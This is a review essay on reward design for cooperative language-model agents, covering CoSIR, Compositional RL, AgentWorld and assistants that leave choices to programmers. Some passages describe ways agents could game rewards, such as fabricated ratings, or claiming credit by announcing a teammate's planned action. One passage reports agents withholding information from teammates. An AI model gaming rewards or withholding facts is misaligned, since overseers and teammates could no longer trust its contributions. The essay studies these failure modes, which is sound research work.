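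Ana then writes that Central's building is in poor condition and Hilltop's is good. For Ben and Cara, the chance that Hilltop is better rises to 86%, and all three now vote for it. Team surprisal falls from 4.6 bits to 0.8, so the message is worth 3.8 bits.

Ben could also have asked Ana about Hilltop's building. The program scores a request immediately by assuming that the teammate will answer truthfully. Ana's answer would raise Ben's and Cara's estimates to 50%, a gain of 2.2 bits. The rules cap the reward for a request at 2 bits and reduce it if Ana may not get another turn. CollabLLM has to simulate the rest of the conversation to value a question, but this program can calculate the value from the table.

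Some of the rules prevent easy ways to cheat. Each stated rating deducts 0.01 from the speaker's reward, so repeating what everyone knows loses points. A statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker has seen the rating or heard it from a teammate. A lucky guess therefore earns nothing, and a fabricated rating loses another 0.04. Speakers also face no extra penalty for honestly reporting a weakness of the best option. They lose only the usual 0.01, even if this may make the team less likely to choose that option for a while.

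To reward listening, the program also asks agents for private answers, in which they choose an option and add up the ratings they know. An agent's score for the choice is the probability that the option is best given the agent's evidence, so an agent with misleading evidence doesn't lose points for following it. Its score for the sums is the fraction it gets right. After Ana's message, Ben would earn 1.86 for choosing Hilltop and getting both sums right, or 1.14 for choosing Central with the same sums.

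### Giving credit to parts of a message

One message can contain a useful rating, a repetition and a pointless question, so CoSIR scores them separately. A fixed language model and a set of text rules pick out the ratings and requests. Teammates in this game miss 30% of ordinary messages, so the program multiplies the message's value by 0.7. It then divides the result among the message's ratings, mainly by checking how much value the message would lose without each one. Ana's 3.8 bits become about 2.65, and her two ratings get half each because either alone would have helped equally. Training applies each rating's reward only to the words that state it, and a request's score mainly to the words that make it.

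At every turn, the policy writes 16 possible messages. The program scores all of them but picks one at random to continue the discussion. It can therefore compare the messages from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with a human partner.

Chen and colleagues trained three small models this way, then tested them on seven other team tasks, including decisions with hidden facts, mathematics and logic puzzles. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same game with a reward for the team's final result only:

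| Average score on the seven tasks | Untrained | Team result only | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Every CoSIR model improved at least slightly on all seven tasks, and scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following changed by less than one point. Skills learned in a simple game with ratings therefore carried over to other kinds of discussion. CoSIR differs from the team-result reward in both what the program scores and how precisely it assigns credit, so either could explain the difference in their results.

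In one test problem, similar to the example above, four agents had to choose a warehouse after a storm. Before training, two of them never mentioned that one site had lost its generator and that another was the only one with a full staff, and the team chose a building that had lost half its roof. After training, the agents shared both facts in the first round and the team chose correctly.

The average change was smaller. On problems of this kind, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts after training, up from 68.5%. An AI judge found that agents ignored their teammates in fewer conversations (22.8%, down from 26.3%) but withheld information in about as many (18.7% and 18.5%).

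### Rewarding the team's result with fixed partners

*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy using only a program's score of the team's final answer. The policy works with three larger models that stay fixed during training. Everything the policy writes during a run gets the team's score, so a wrong suggestion can earn full marks if the team still reaches the right answer.

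The goal is to train the policy's *marginal contribution*, the team's score with the policy minus its score without it. The group-relative method makes it unnecessary to measure the score without the policy, because subtracting the group's mean cancels that score out. Suppose the partners would average 0.6 on a question by themselves, and four runs with the policy score 1, 0, 1 and 1. The contributions are 0.4, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.15. Subtracting that mean gives +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 and +0.25. Subtracting the raw scores' mean, 0.75, from the raw scores gives the same four numbers.

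This saves computation, but it also means that training for marginal contribution is the same as training on the raw team result. The comparison also doesn't isolate what the policy did in any one run. The partners' replies vary too, so when a run fails because a partner made an unusual mistake, the policy's messages still lose credit. The policy's own effect becomes clear only as this variation averages out over many runs. Each training step used 64 team runs, eight for each of eight questions.

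Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B with gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on eight tasks, using three ways of combining the models' work. The alternatives included ordinary training on the policy's own answers and a prompt explaining how the team works:

| Average team score (out of 100) | Untrained policy | Best alternative | Compositional RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the answers and merge the best | 57.2 | 58.8 | 62.0 |
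| Debate | 57.4 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Select from several models' answers | 59.2 | 61.0 | 64.6 |

The gains over the untrained policy are 4.0 to 5.4 points, and the team improved in all 24 combinations of task and method. In debate, though, the 1.1-point lead over the best alternative is within the margin of error.

The policy also became better at solving problems alone, which could explain some of the gain, but one comparison suggests it doesn't explain all of it. The policy trained in the third setting scored 52.3 alone, and a policy trained only on its own answers scored 52.6. Their teams scored 64.6 and 60.3, respectively, so the policy trained in the third setting evidently learned something that a solo test doesn't measure. Part of what it learned may be brevity. On one chemistry question, its contribution shrank from 34,350 characters to 4,059.

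Feng and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over. On 40 olympiad problems not used in training, the team's score rose by 7.5 points, or only three problems. The score also rose in all four tests with new ways of combining the models.

The evidence on new partners is weaker. When the researchers replaced the three partners with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 and retrained the policy with them, the team's score on a test of writing faster graphics-chip code rose from 0.174 to 0.254. Because they retrained the policy, the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained with one set of partners can help another. In Overcooked, agents trained with varied partners did better with people than agents trained only with copies of themselves.

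### How much of a team's effort counted?

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure how efficiently a team reaches its result. They wrote 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. The agents have different skills and can coordinate only by chat, and a program checks whether they completed each task.

In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. To calculate the measure, an AI judge starts from the action that completed the staff and works backwards one round at a time. It marks every action that helped make a later marked action possible, such as handing over logs. In one run, the judge marked 12 of 27 actions, or 44%.

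| Model | Tasks solved | Useful actions, all tasks | Useful actions, solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 32.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 29.4% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 20.6% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 12.5% | about 62% |

The last figure in the table follows from the two before it. Two other models, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma 4 26B, solved 38.0% and a provisional 34.7%. Shu and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, so 52.0% isn't the limit of what AI teams can do.

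In the tasks that teams solved, about 60% of the agents' actions contributed to success, and the models differed little. The paper's conclusion that less than a third of actions contributed, even with the best model, is misleading because that average counts every failed task as zero, so it mostly reflects the success rate.

The judge's yes-or-no decisions are easier to check than a rating of teamwork from 1 to 5. A human annotator agreed with 69 of 84 decisions, and three judges ranked the four models in the same order. But the judge was told to include anything "even somewhat helpful", so the true share of useful actions is probably lower.

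Shu and colleagues use the measure only for evaluation. As a reward, it would discourage sensible precautions, because a warning about a danger that never arrives counts as a wasted action. A policy could also raise its score by announcing what a teammate was about to do anyway, if the judge accepted this as help with coordination. Sending more messages doesn't seem to solve the problem. GPT-5 Mini sent about 44 per task and Gemini 3 Flash only 11.

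### Leaving decisions to the person

None of these three projects included human partners. The closest test with people concerns a different part of teamwork, knowing when to stop. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common complaint about coding assistants. The assistant suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it but then has to fix a decision the assistant got wrong.

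Ellis and colleagues address this by having assistants complete only what is predictable. A language model estimates the probability of each token in code that has already been written, and a program multiplies these probabilities. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.30. The running product is 0.95, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, the training example stops after the third token, because the fourth is probably a real choice for the programmer. They trained assistants to imitate these shortened completions, without reinforcement learning or human ratings.

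Eighteen programmers compared one of these assistants with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. But the trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so the programmers may have liked being interrupted less.

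Predictability is still only a proxy for what people are happy to hand over to a model. Most job applicants won't mind if a model completes "I am writing to apply for the position of", but a student learning to program may want to type even the predictable parts, because that is how they learn them.

### What a program can check

These experiments have made four parts of teamwork checkable, at least in restricted settings:

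| Part of teamwork | How the program scores it | What the program must have |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | Fall in team surprisal | All the facts, the best choice, and a record of who knows what |
| Asking a useful question | Expected fall if a teammate answers truthfully | The same, including who has the answer |
| Using what others said | Private choices and sums | A record of what each member has heard |
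| Contributing to the result | Team scores over repeated runs | A way to score the result, and partners that don't change between runs |

The first two depend on a stored answer, much as CollabLLM depends on reference solutions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to value information. In their program, listeners also believe every report. A real colleague may doubt a correct warning or miss its importance, so a message with a calculated value of 3.8 bits may have no effect.

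There is still no check on whether the work was divided fairly. A member's marginal contribution, which is how much the team's result changes when that member is removed, is a poor substitute. If two members both know the decisive fact, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal contribution of zero even though the team needs one of them. The *Shapley value*, a standard tool from game theory, avoids this by averaging a member's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. Feng and colleagues compared the two measures on a small group of models and found that their rankings agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.42).

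Even the Shapley value divides only the credit for the result, so it can't determine whether one person minded doing all the dull work. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) describes a tool that ten people used to inspect logs of their travel planning with a language model. Such logs can help show who decided what, but the people still have to say whether they wanted the decisions divided that way.

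None of these methods scores rapport, and rewarding speed alone can harm it. In *CollabBench*, an agent rewarded only for speed was efficient but cold. An agent trained with partners who had no distinct personalities also gradually stopped communicating, so the choice of training partner can matter as well as the reward.

If a person says which parts of the work they want to do themselves, a program can check whether the model left those parts to them. For example, if someone writing a job application letter asks the model to mark weak sentences but not rewrite them, the program can compare the two versions to check that the wording hasn't changed. But people rarely list such wishes in advance, and the writer may realize they wanted to write a paragraph themselves only after the model has finished it.
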